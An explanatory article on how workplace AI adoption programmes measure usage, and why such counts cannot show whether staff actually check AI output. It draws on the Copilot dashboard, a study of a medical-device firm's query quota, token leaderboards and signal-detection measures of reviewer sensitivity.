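# Workplace AI programmes: adoption metrics and evidence that staff can supervise AI

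## What AI adoption programmes count and what supervising an AI system requires

A workplace AI programme is an organised effort to get staff to use artificial intelligence in their ordinary work, such as drafting letters, summarising meetings or screening job applications. Its methods come from change management, the business discipline of moving employees from one way of working to another. These programmes usually track progress with usage metrics, such as how many people used the tool this month or how many requests they typed.

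AI systems make mistakes, and many organisations rely on the staff who use these systems to catch them. Supervising an AI system means checking its outputs or actions, with the ability and authority to correct or stop them. A person can use an AI tool all day without supervising it, so counting the staff who use the tool does not measure how many of them could tell when it is wrong.

### How an adoption programme runs

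Microsoft's twelve-step playbook for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office software, is a fair example of an adoption programme. A company gives its first licences to whole teams, so that colleagues can learn from one another, and sets up an AI council with an executive sponsor (a senior manager who backs the effort) and members from IT, change management and risk. It then starts a user community, finds "champions" who show their colleagues what the tool is good for, keeps training going, measures usage on a dashboard throughout, and celebrates successes publicly. The fourth step comes closest to supervision, advising companies to manage people's expectations of what Copilot can do and of when to rely on human expertise, but none of the twelve steps assigns anyone to check what Copilot produces.

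Much of this follows an older theory of how individuals change. Prosci, a change-management firm founded in 1994, sells training in a model called ADKAR, which stands for awareness, desire, knowledge, ability and reinforcement. An employee first understands why the change is happening, then decides to take part, learns how ("I know how to…" in Prosci's slides), becomes able to do it ("I am able to…"), and keeps doing it. Prosci's *AI Adoption* applies the model to AI: executives explain the purpose, staff see what they stand to gain, courses teach the tool, coaching and practice on real problems build ability, and leaders keep rewarding the new habits. It also cites a Prosci survey of 1,107 professionals, in which 63% of organisations named human factors as a primary challenge and 43% of respondents blamed failed AI adoption on weak executive sponsorship. Prosci sells services meant to address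 both problems, which is a reason to treat the percentages with caution.

The useful part of ADKAR here is the gap between knowledge, its third element, and ability, its fourth. Tim Creasey, the firm's chief innovation officer, defines ability as showing the new behaviour well enough to reach the expected performance. In *Ability*, he warns that the gap can be very large and that closing it takes practice, time, coaching and feedback. In *The ADKAR Model*, Taylor gives the example of her one season of softball, at age six, when she understood everything her coaches had taught her about batting but hardly ever hit the ball.

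Change management also distinguishes ability from use. Creasey's *3 Factors of Change Which Define or Constrain Project ROI* separates how fast people take up a change, how many of them do, and how well they perform once they have. In its worked example, a company spends $20,000 on a change that should save $5,000 a month for ten months through the work of two employees. If all goes to plan, the return is 150%. If both employees adopt the change but achieve only 70% of the savings, the return falls to 75%, even though the count of users is still two out of two.

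Creasey, however, measures proficiency against whatever level the project's designers expected. His example is a call centre that wants to cut its calls from 90 seconds to 75. Catching an AI system's wrong answers is therefore part of ability only if the programme's designers expect staff to do it, in which case the programme has to teach it and check for it. If they expect only faster drafts, an employee can complete all five steps of ADKAR without ever catching a wrong answer.

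### What the dashboard counts

Microsoft's documentation for the Copilot Dashboard, current in 2026, defines an active user as an employee who took at least one intentional Copilot action in the previous 28 days. Someone who asked for a single email summary three weeks ago therefore counts the same as a colleague who uses the tool every hour. Other measures distinguish between them. A usage-intensity view groups people by whether they used Copilot one to five times, six to ten times, or eleven or more times in the period, and another view shows in how many of the four weeks they used it. Returning users are people with at least one action in both the current period and the one before. A breakdown by application shows whether people use Copilot in Teams, Outlook, Word, Excel, PowerPoint or the chat window.

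Microsoft tries to keep empty activity out of these totals. When Copilot produces a summary unprompted, the dashboard counts it only if the user viewed it, for example by expanding the summary of a document. This is the closest the adoption figures come to measuring attention, but they record only that someone opened the summary, not whether they compared it with the document.

Since October 2025 companies have also been able to compare their Copilot adoption with that of others. According to *Benchmarks to compare Copilot adoption coming to Copilot Dashboard*, by the Microsoft employee who posts as zachminers (2025), a company sees its percentage of active users beside the top 10% and top 25% of similar companies and of companies overall. Similar companies can be those in the same industry, of the same size or with headquarters in the same region, and every comparison group contains at least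 20 companies. Inside the company, the dashboard calculates an expected figure for each group of staff from its mix of roles. Microsoft's *Track Adoption Trends and Export Insights with Copilot and Agent Analytics* promotes the comparisons as "a clear signal of where Copilot is taking hold". That is reasonable, but companies can easily start treating a ranked figure as a target, and staff can raise their usage without doing better work.

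The main figure on the dashboard's impact page, "Copilot assisted hours", multiplies the number of actions by a fixed time allowance. Each search or summary counts for six minutes, based on a study of 163 workers looking for information, and each act of creation counts for six minutes, based on a study of 147 people drafting a blog post. Summarised meetings count for their own length. The dashboard can then convert these hours into a dollar value, by default at $72 each. Ten email drafts therefore count as one assisted hour, worth $72, whether or not the drafts were sound. Microsoft calls the figure a broad approximation.

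The remaining metrics measure what users think of the tool. The satisfaction rate is the share of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that are thumbs-up. Companies can add survey answers to statements such as "Using Copilot helps improve the quality of my work or output". Bad output lowers these scores only if users notice that it is bad.

It is reasonable for a product built to measure adoption to report only these figures. They become a problem when an organisation has no others and reads them as evidence that its people are in control. *Practical Scenarios*, a community-written guide that Microsoft hosts but does not endorse as official, calls licences, prompts and tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) the wrong things to measure. Its proposed replacements include verified accuracy and assessments of users' competence. The guide cites a report by the software vendor AvePoint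 in which 89.6% of organisations tracked usage and far fewer measured any effect on people or the business.

### The parts of supervision

The missing figures would have to cover what human oversight of AI requires. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides this oversight into monitoring and intervening, and lists what each requires. One of its examples is a radiologist working with a tool that checks head scans for bleeding, marks suspect regions and gives a probability. The tool could miss a small bleed.

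Four conditions must all hold for the radiologist to correct the tool's error. First, she has to notice it, which means looking at the scan as well as the tool's score, for long enough to see what the tool did not mark. Second, she has to judge whether the faint patch is a bleed, which takes experience, a clear standard for what counts as a fault and, ideally, feedback on her earlier judgements. Third, she needs the authority to change the report. Gaube and colleagues rightly include skill and willingness alongside formal permission, because a trainee who sees the bleed but expects trouble for contradicting the software may say nothing even if she has permission. Fourth, she has to be able to make the correction in time, since an amended report the next morning may be no use to the patient.

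Supervisors can also err by rejecting sound outputs. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, the problem of telling a real signal from noise. A supervisor who rejected every output would let no errors through but would make the tool worthless. Under the most demanding standard they describe, the supervisor must step in on wrong outputs and leave sound ones alone, well enough that person and machine together do better than either would separately.

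They also insist that oversight "does not arise incidentally". Somebody has to assign people to it, train them for it and give it a place in the organisation. One person may both use and oversee the system, as is normal in an office with Copilot. But the company has often assigned that person only to use it. It issues a licence, offers a course on prompts, and assumes that the employee will check the output.

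The employee may instead fall into passive approval, which means accepting AI outputs without examining them closely enough to notice an error. This can happen even when she has the information, authority and time to check them. Some workplaces set productivity targets that reward quick acceptance, which may encourage the habit. Gaube and colleagues warn that the result is an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so. This also matters legally now that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

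### Why people stop looking

Passive approval existed long before chatbots. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have spent decades investigating why pilots and plant operators did not react to failing systems, and they have found more than one cause.

One problem is that attention declines over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, drawing on Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance experiments, wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites later studies with the same result for rare and unpredictable signals.

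Complacency is different because it develops through experience with a reliable system. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions require that a person monitoring an automated system checks it less than the task calls for, and that performance suffers as a result. In one experiment the paper describes, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but they still did worse than people doing the task by hand. Researchers have observed complacency in experts as well as novices. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, doctors using decision software are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been right, they are handling several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over.

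Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when available evidence shows it is wrong. The idea comes from research in aviation and healthcare. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, who described people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Their definition covers errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as with the radiologist's overlooked bleed. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* links the bias to a general preference for less mental effort and notes that a lack of attention is also central to complacency.

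Of these findings, the half-hour limit probably applies least to an office worker with an AI assistant. It concerns people watching for rare events, and someone rewriting an AI draft is working with the material the whole time. Bainbridge observed that operators running a plant by hand notice abnormal readings on the instruments they are using but may miss changes on the others. An employee who approves forty finished summaries in a row is closer to the person watching for rare events. Complacency and automation bias can develop without a long watch if the tool is usually right and the person has other things to do.

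Trust in AI can help adoption but weaken supervision. Prosci's *4 Research-Based Insights for Successful Campus AI Rollouts*, which draws on a 2026 survey of 1,553 employees, lists trust in AI-generated work among the factors that distinguish successful rollouts. Yet *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people who trusted the automation more monitored it less effectively. A programme that raises trust without teaching people where the tool fails is therefore likely to lead to more use and less checking.

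### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's paper covers more than attention. It discusses chemical plants and flight decks, where designers regarded the human operator as unreliable and automated as much of the job as they could. The operator was left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which tended to be the hard ones: watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

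Bainbridge's central irony is that automation also removes the operator's practice. Manual skill decays without use. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they build that knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they have less. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. The best systems, which fail least often, might therefore need the greatest investment in training.

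Bainbridge also saw a problem in asking operators to check a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. Operators can at most judge whether the result looks acceptable, and she called the monitor's job impossible if human judgement was too weak for the task in the first place. The difficulty depends on the work. Anyone can check a quoted figure against its source, but a forecast is harder to check if the company bought the system to improve on human forecasts. Requiring operators to keep a log is a classic way to hold their attention, but she doubted it would help because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

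*Ironies of Automation* is an argument with supporting studies, not an experiment, and its cases involve valves and aircraft. Still, *The Ironies of Automation Still Going Strong at 30* found, in case studies from three fields that depend heavily on technology, that the ironies remained even though the machines had become faster and more reliable.

Creasey, in describing ADKAR, and Bainbridge both say that ability comes from practice with feedback. An adoption programme gives staff practice in using the tool, but to judge its output they need practice in the work that the tool now does for them. As adoption figures improve, staff may be getting less of that practice.

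Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by its outcome, fewer and less severe harms, and list how to evaluate it among the open problems. Outcomes alone can't show whether staff supervise well, because an office where nothing has gone wrong may have careful supervisors or may just have had a good model and few difficult cases. Managers and researchers have instead used adoption figures, the quality of finished work, records of approvals and overrides, mistakes planted among real outputs, and exams taken beforehand. They choose different measures because they disagree about what would show that a person is supervising competently.

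## The case for measuring adoption first, and what usage targets produced

An organisation that has just paid for an AI tool usually wants to know first whether anyone is using it. Most people who defend measuring adoption first accept that use is not the goal. Conaway (2026), writing for DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, argues in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* that adoption does not guarantee impact, but that teams "cannot achieve impact without baseline adoption". If a company buys an assistant for its sales staff and they never open it, it will have no effect on sales, and there will be no supervision to assess.

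The first attempts also cost the learner something. Someone who can write a report in an hour by the usual route may need longer the first time with an AI tool, and the benefit comes later, if at all. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, that most people will not try anything new without an incentive. In a DORA survey that Conaway cites, about 30% of developers trusted AI output only a little or not at all, so a company that waits for volunteers may wait a long time. (Some of those sceptics may also be its more careful checkers.)

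Usage counts are also easy to collect and compare. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, prefers to judge engineers by long-term outcomes, but concedes that these arrive late and are hard to measure or separate from other trends. A count of queries is available for every employee the next morning, in the same unit. It also identifies heavy users, who may have worked out something worth teaching. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, quotes Farhan Thawar, Shopify's head of engineering, who wanted to know why a top user had spent, say, $1,000 in a month, in case that person was building something great.

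Some advocates add that adopting AI too slowly is a worse mistake than overspending on it. Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, an opinion piece in Fortune, argues that a company can recover from overspending by the next quarter but cannot recover from being left behind. This argument depends on early adopters keeping their lead, which is hard to know in advance. It also covers only the cost of the tool. Cutting the AI budget next quarter would not correct wrong answers that staff had already sent to customers.

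### A quota of 200 queries a month

Press reports can show that some staff game a usage target, but not how many do. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses much better data: the full text and time of every query that employees of a large Chinese medical-device company typed into its internal AI assistant between March and December 2025. The University of Hong Kong researchers call the company MedTech Corp to protect its identity.

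MedTech had built the assistant on DeepSeek's language models and trained it further on the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could get a customer profile and a sales pitch in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes by manual search. The company opened the tool to all non-production staff on 1 March. By the end of the month, only 14.8% of them had submitted a query.

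On 31 March the chief executive's office made AI use compulsory, requiring each of about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. Missing the target once led to a formal warning, and repeatedly missing it led to a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

First-time use then jumped. Another 31% of employees tried the assistant in the first month of the quota, about twice as many as in the month of voluntary access, which brought the total to 46% by the end of April. The quota is the obvious explanation, although some of these people would have tried the tool anyway, and there was no exempt group to compare with because the quota began in every branch on the same day. By the end of June, after three months of compulsory use, the total had reached 59.1%, so about four in ten employees had still never typed a query.

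The people who did use the assistant mostly aimed for the target of 200 queries a month. In a given month, 12% of active users submitted exactly 200 queries, and 95% submitted no more than 220. Economists call this kind of clustering "bunching". If employees had typed a query whenever they had something to ask, their totals would have been spread out, with no cluster at 200. Staff also submitted more queries as the end of the month approached, from about 3% of the month's total on each workday in the first half to 7–8% on each of the last few workdays.

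Gong and colleagues then examined what people had asked. They counted a query as low quality if it exactly repeated one the same employee had sent earlier that month, or if it was personal or off-task. Off-task queries included a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish. A language model sorted the queries by relevance, given the employee's job but not the date or the quota in force. On a sample of 1,000 queries, it agreed closely with the majority view of three human annotators (a kappa of 0.815, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Under the 200-query quota, 31% of queries were low quality.

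The 31% could be too high, because some people repeat a question in the hope of a better answer, or too low, because an employee could get a pointless but work-related query past the repetition test by changing one word. Gong and colleagues point out that the repeats clustered near the monthly deadline and became rarer when the quota fell, which makes padding the more likely explanation for most of them.

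### Halving the quota

In July headquarters cut the quota from 200 to 100 because branches had reported that staff found the higher number time-consuming and difficult. Nobody at headquarters had looked at the content of the queries. The chief executive's office announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, and some branches waited for written confirmation while others acted at once. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July, eight switched later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old quota in December. The assistant's screen showed employees their running total but not the target, so they learned of the change only when their branch told them.

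This administrative muddle lets the researchers isolate the effect of the lower quota. A plain comparison of June with August would mix it up with everything else that changed over the summer, such as growing familiarity with the tool or seasonal demand. Gong and colleagues instead used a method called difference-in-differences. In its simplest form, they take the change in the branches that moved to 100 and subtract the change over the same months in the branches that stayed at 200. The full version is a regression:

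*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β · LowerTargetⱼₜ + εᵢⱼₜ

Here *Y* is an outcome, such as the number of queries employee *i* in branch *j* sent in month *t*. αᵢ accounts for whatever is constant about that employee, and λₜ for whatever affected all branches in that month. LowerTarget equals 1 once the branch has switched and 0 before, β is the effect of switching, and ε is the remaining variation.

The estimate is causal only if the two sets of branches would have followed parallel trends without the change. Nobody can prove that, but the supporting evidence is good. Before the change, the branches had similar staff and usage, none of the measured characteristics predicted when a branch would switch, and trends stayed level until the switch. In branches that had not switched, monthly totals kept bunching near 200, so employees evidently still thought the old quota applied.

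| Monthly outcome per employee | Effect of the lower quota | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 (a 30% fall) | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to 7.5 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | roughly 1% to 15% |

About 90% of the lost queries were therefore repeated or off-task. The small fall in other work-related queries is not statistically significant, although the interval does not rule out a real loss. When Gong and colleagues allowed each branch its own trend, the estimated loss grew to 8.7 queries a month and became marginally significant.

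The average also combines two groups that moved in opposite directions. After the cut, employees who had been close to the old quota sent about 20 fewer non-repeated, work-related queries a month, while everyone else sent about 14 more. The higher quota may therefore have sustained some real use along with the padding, which a defender of usage targets could fairly cite. It is less clear how useful those 20 queries were, since an employee trying to reach 200 can ask a work-related question without needing the answer.

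Sales figures existed for just over 500 salespeople in eight branches. The 7% rise held when Gong and colleagues dropped each branch in turn, but the estimate is imprecise because there were so few branches. They cannot tell whether the gain came from less time spent filling the quota, better use of the tool, or the end of a monthly rush that interfered with selling.

They also compared each salesperson's months of heavier and lighter use of the tool. Sales were slightly higher in months with more work-related queries and slightly lower in months with more repeated or off-task queries. The total number of queries, the figure the company enforced, had no clear relationship with sales.

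None of this measures whether staff supervise the AI. Gong and colleagues classified the relevance of queries but did not test whether staff checked the answers, and they acknowledge that they do not know whether employees used them. A salesperson who asks about a particular device for a particular hospital gets the top relevance score whether she checks the reply against the product file or repeats its mistakes to the customer. Sales are a better sign of value than query counts, but she can also make a sale based on a wrong claim.

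### Token leaderboards and Goodhart's law

In the spring of 2026, American technology companies tried a looser version of the same approach, counting tokens instead of queries and using rankings instead of fines. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 was not using $250,000 worth of tokens. Using as many tokens as possible became known as "tokenmaxxing".

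An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's AI model Claude. Munis (2026) reported that it tracked token use across more than 85,000 employees and listed the top 250 users, with titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". Staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. Gergely estimates that these would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices and thinks Meta may have paid over $100 million even with a discount.

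Meta engineers told Gergely that many colleagues were running an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) that used huge numbers of tokens with little or no result. One engineer blamed some service failures on what looked like careless AI-written code. The leaderboard disappeared in April, days after the news site The Information revealed it. According to Shopifreaks' *Meta’s Claudeonomics AI token leaderboard was taken down* (2026), a company spokesperson said the leaderboard's creator had chosen to remove it.

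Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. A dashboard called Kirorank scored staff on their use of Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*, employees used another in-house tool, MeshClaw, to run agents on non-essential tasks. Amazon had told them that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching anyway, as Roytburg notes. The company dropped Kirorank in May. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI", and Amazon said the dashboard had never been an approved tool.

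Some people who inflated their usage counts were not trying to win. A fairly new engineer at Microsoft told Gergely that they asked the AI questions the documentation would have answered faster, and had it build prototypes only to throw them away, because they did not want to look like someone who used too little AI. At Salesforce, engineers could see a minimum expected spend and what each colleague had spent, and many aimed for slightly above the average. These are anonymous accounts given to a critic of the practice, and they cannot show how common padding was. MedTech's 31% is a better guide to its scale, although staff there faced fines and most were not programmers.

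The usual explanation for this is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". When nobody rewards token use, a developer with a high count has probably been getting work done with AI, because there is little other reason to use so many tokens. Once the company rewards the count, developers have a reason to raise it without doing useful work, for example by running an agent overnight on a project that nobody wants. Managers can't tell the difference from the count alone, and it becomes a less reliable measure of work as more people do this.

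Usage targets could also weaken supervision directly. Conaway warns that developers with an incentive to maximise output may become more willing to accept low-quality AI code without rigorous review. This is a prediction rather than a measured effect, but it is plausible because time spent reading code does not add to a developer's token count.

### How companies revised the incentives

By the summer, many companies had turned against tokenmaxxing because of its cost. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites an Axios report that one unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in a month. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Uber limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month. Meta and AT&T also introduced caps. Caps limit wasteful spending but don't improve supervision, because an employee can stay well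 under $1,500 and still approve everything the AI produces without reading it.

Amazon kept its counts but told managers to read them differently. In October Terkowitz called measures such as token use and tool adoption "deeply flawed" and "disconnected from what matters", but added that they correlate well with the results Amazon cares about. Flawed measures can still correlate with results, for example if strong teams took up AI early. In that case, pushing a weaker team to use more tokens would not make it stronger. At MedTech total queries did not track sales, but employees there faced a quota enforced with fines, so one would expect the correlation to fail under Goodhart's law.

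Terkowitz advises managers to find out why the bottom tenth of staff by usage use AI so little, and to check whether the top tenth deliver correspondingly more. Terkowitz also says that engineers whose work does not benefit from the current tools should document why, calling this "a finding, not a failing". Of these schemes, this one comes closest to rewarding staff for knowing where the AI falls short.

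*Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) adds that Amazon has adopted "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, rather than raw token totals. Tilo also notes that the October memo does not say whether usage figures affect formal reviews or promotions. Given what happened in the spring, engineers may well assume that they do.

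Shopify celebrated its heaviest token users on a leaderboard in 2025, but Gergely thinks it largely avoided staff padding their usage. It later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition and added automatic cut-offs for sudden spikes in spending. The cut-offs caught runaway agents and exposed faults in Shopify's systems. Thawar, the head of engineering, also asks the biggest spenders what they are doing. This is probably a strong deterrent, since few people would want to explain a pointless project to him.

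Shopify still has trouble with the AI output that staff send. In September its chief executive, Tobias Lütke, complained of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review. The dashboard shows whoever generated the material as an active user, even when someone else has to check it.

Conaway calls individual scores harmful and company-wide totals meaningless, and suggests counting tokens by team, application or use case instead. That would remove much of the pressure on individuals to inflate their usage, but it would also make it harder to find people who have never started using AI, which individual counts do well.

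### What usage counts are still good for

Where employees have a reason to inflate their usage, a zero is more reliable than a high figure. Nobody at MedTech had anything to gain by appearing not to use the assistant. When a manager there saw that an employee had sent no queries by June, she could be fairly sure he was not using it, though he may have been using his own chatbot. She could infer much less from a colleague's 200 queries. She could then ask the employee with no queries whether he lacked training, feared for his job or had found the tool useless.

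A mandate can also get people started. Most of MedTech's staff ignored a tool that could apparently save them half an hour before a hospital visit, and many tried it only when they had to. The quota may not need to be high. First use rose briefly around the switch to 100 queries, so the lower quota does not seem to have discouraged newcomers. Gong and colleagues do not conclude that lower is always better, because a very small quota might not get people past the first awkward attempts, and their data cannot identify the best level.

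For a company in MedTech's position, the evidence supports starting with a modest quota, then reviewing what staff ask and being ready to lower the quota. MedTech had every query on file and could have found the padding within weeks, but it lowered the quota only because staff complained about the time it took to meet.

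## Why usage figures cannot separate checking from passive approval

Even without any padding, MedTech's query counts would not have shown which salespeople checked the assistant's answers. Careful and careless employees can both easily ask 100 real questions about their work each month.

### What a count does to the odds

An observation helps to choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one of them than under the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* calls this comparison a likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, uses it to turn the odds before the observation into the odds after it:

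P(careful | count) / P(passive | count) = [P(careful) / P(passive)] × [P(count | careful) / P(count | passive)]

The upright bar means "given", so P(count | careful) is the probability that a careful reviewer produces this count.

Suppose a manager thinks that three in four of her staff check what the AI gives them and the rest approve it passively. The odds that any one employee is careful rather than passive are then 3 to 1. She learns that an employee handled 1,000 AI outputs last quarter. If half of the careful reviewers and half of the passive ones handle that many, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1. The odds would also stay the same if only one in a hundred of each group did, because even a very unusual count can't distinguish the groups if it is equally common in both.

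Collecting more counts does not help either. If monthly usage reports are equally likely from a careful reviewer and a passive one, a year of them would leave the manager's odds that the reviewer is careful at 3:1. Four independent observations that are each twice as likely from a careful reviewer would raise those odds to 48:1, because each one doubles them.

A count of 1,000 outputs is still excellent evidence that the employee has adopted the tool, because nobody who ignores it produces that many outputs with it.

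The ratio of 1 is an assumption about the workplace and does not follow from Bayes' rule. It is most plausible where all reviewers get the same amount of work from a queue, because the queue then determines the count. Where people choose how much to use the tool, careful and passive reviewers may well produce different counts, but the careful reviewers will not always have the higher ones.

### Measuring how well someone checks

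Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to monitoring, can also be used to measure what usage figures leave out. It separates how well a person can detect errors from how readily they report them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI, with the AI's error as the signal.

The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some sound outputs look odd and some wrong ones read smoothly. If we plot the impressions from each group, we get two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, or d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between their averages, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) measures in standard deviations. When d' is zero, the curves coincide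 and the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from sound ones. The reviewer also has a threshold, the level of suspicion at which they object.

Nobody can observe these impressions directly, but two rates are enough to calculate d'. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. Then:

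d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who catches 84% of errors and wrongly changes 16% of sound outputs therefore has a d' of about 2. A reviewer who changes 84% of all outputs, sound or not, has the same catch rate but a d' of 0.

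### Two reviewers with the same usage

In a hypothetical example, two people each review 1,000 letters that an AI system has drafted for an insurer's customers. Each person's batch includes 50 letters with a mistake. Reviewer A checks each letter against the customer's file. Reviewer B does not, but rewords about one letter in seventeen, chosen more or less at random.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (on average) |
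|---|---|---|
| Letters handled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong letters caught, of 50 | 40 | 3 |
| Correct letters wrongly changed, of 950 | 20 | 57 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 6% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.1% | 6% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.84 − (−2.03) ≈ 2.9 | 0 |
| Escaped errors | 10 | 47 |

A and B have the same usage figures. Microsoft's dashboard credits six minutes for each act of creation, so it would show 100 assisted hours, worth $7,200, for both. They also change the same number of letters, so their override rates match. But customers receive 10 wrong letters from A and 47 from B.

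B may even be worse than no reviewer. If every needless change spoiled a sound letter, A would send out 30 bad letters and B 104, compared with 50 if nobody had reviewed them. Most needless changes are probably harmless rewording, so B's real figure would be between 47 and 104.

A single letter with a known mistake would be much more informative than the usage report. A corrects such a letter 80% of the time and B 6% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 13. If the manager's staff were all like A or B, and she saw one of them correct the letter, her odds that this person is like A would rise from 3 to 1 to about 40 to 1. If the mistake went through, the odds would fall to about 2 to 3.

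### The threshold for objecting

The catch rate alone is not enough to judge a reviewer, because anyone can raise it by objecting more often. Acoustics Today (2021), a magazine on the science of sound, explains that if two listeners hear equally well, the one more reluctant to report a tone will have fewer hits but also fewer false alarms. The same applies to people reviewing letters. The reviewers below all have A's sensitivity of 2.9 and differ only in how suspicious they must be before they object.

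| Threshold | Wrong letters caught, of 50 | Correct letters wrongly changed, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to object | 31 | 5 |
| Reviewer A | 40 | 20 |
| Quick to object | 47 | 95 |

A company that tells its staff to be more sceptical may therefore see more errors caught without anyone having become better at spotting them. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, warn that a test which scores only hits rewards suspicion. They place true but surprising statements beside the errors and expect the candidate to leave them alone. (They work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing a commercial test of this kind.)

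The best threshold depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. In simplified notation, the formula that Peh and colleagues give is:

β* = [P(correct) / P(wrong)] × [stakes on a correct output / stakes on a wrong output]

β* is how many times likelier an impression must be to come from a wrong output than from a correct one before the reviewer should object. The stakes are the gain from handling that output properly plus the loss from mishandling it. In the insurer's letters, correct ones outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. If the stakes were equal, a reviewer should object only to something 19 times likelier to come from a wrong letter. A objects at about 5.5 times, which is the right threshold if the stakes on a wrong letter are about three and a half times as high. A hospital would presumably want its staff to object much sooner.

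If the AI improved until only five letters in 1,000 were wrong, the odds that a letter was correct would rise from 19:1 to 199:1. With the same stakes, A should then object less readily. Someone who lets more through as the tool improves may be adjusting sensibly rather than becoming complacent, and only d' can help show which.

Sensitivity also has limits. The simple formula is valid only if the two bell curves are equally wide, and it gives all errors equal weight, so A gets the same 2.9 whether the ten mistakes she missed were misspelt street names or wrong payouts. A perfect or zero catch rate also makes z infinite. Peh and colleagues avoid this by adding half a catch to the number of catches and one to the number of errors, so that five out of five becomes 5.5 out of six, or 92%. Calculating sensitivity also requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and a usage dashboard does not contain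 that information.

### When skipping the check raises the count

So far A and B have handled the same number of letters, but in practice B would probably handle more, because reading a customer's file takes time. If A spends three minutes on each letter and B spends one, then in 50 hours A handles 1,000 letters and B handles 3,000. The dashboard would show 300 assisted hours for B and 100 for A, but B would have let about 141 errors through, while A would still have let through 10.

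Here the likelihood ratio is no longer 1. If passive reviewers are three times as likely as careful ones to reach some high count, reaching it turns even odds that a person is passive into odds of 3 to 1. A manager who rewards the highest throughput in such an office would mostly be rewarding people who don't check. To avoid this problem, Peh and colleagues record each candidate's time but leave it out of the score, because a candidate who sends off the AI's answer unread will always finish first. They compare speeds only among candidates who have passed.

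*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) gives some idea of how much speed can vary without any difference in judgement. In its experiment, 290 people decided whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some got a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Others got no recommendation but could explore the evidence for and against the theme. The first group took 28.9 seconds on average and the second 48.5. That is about 125 decisions an hour against 74, so the first group would appear two-thirds more productive in a throughput report.

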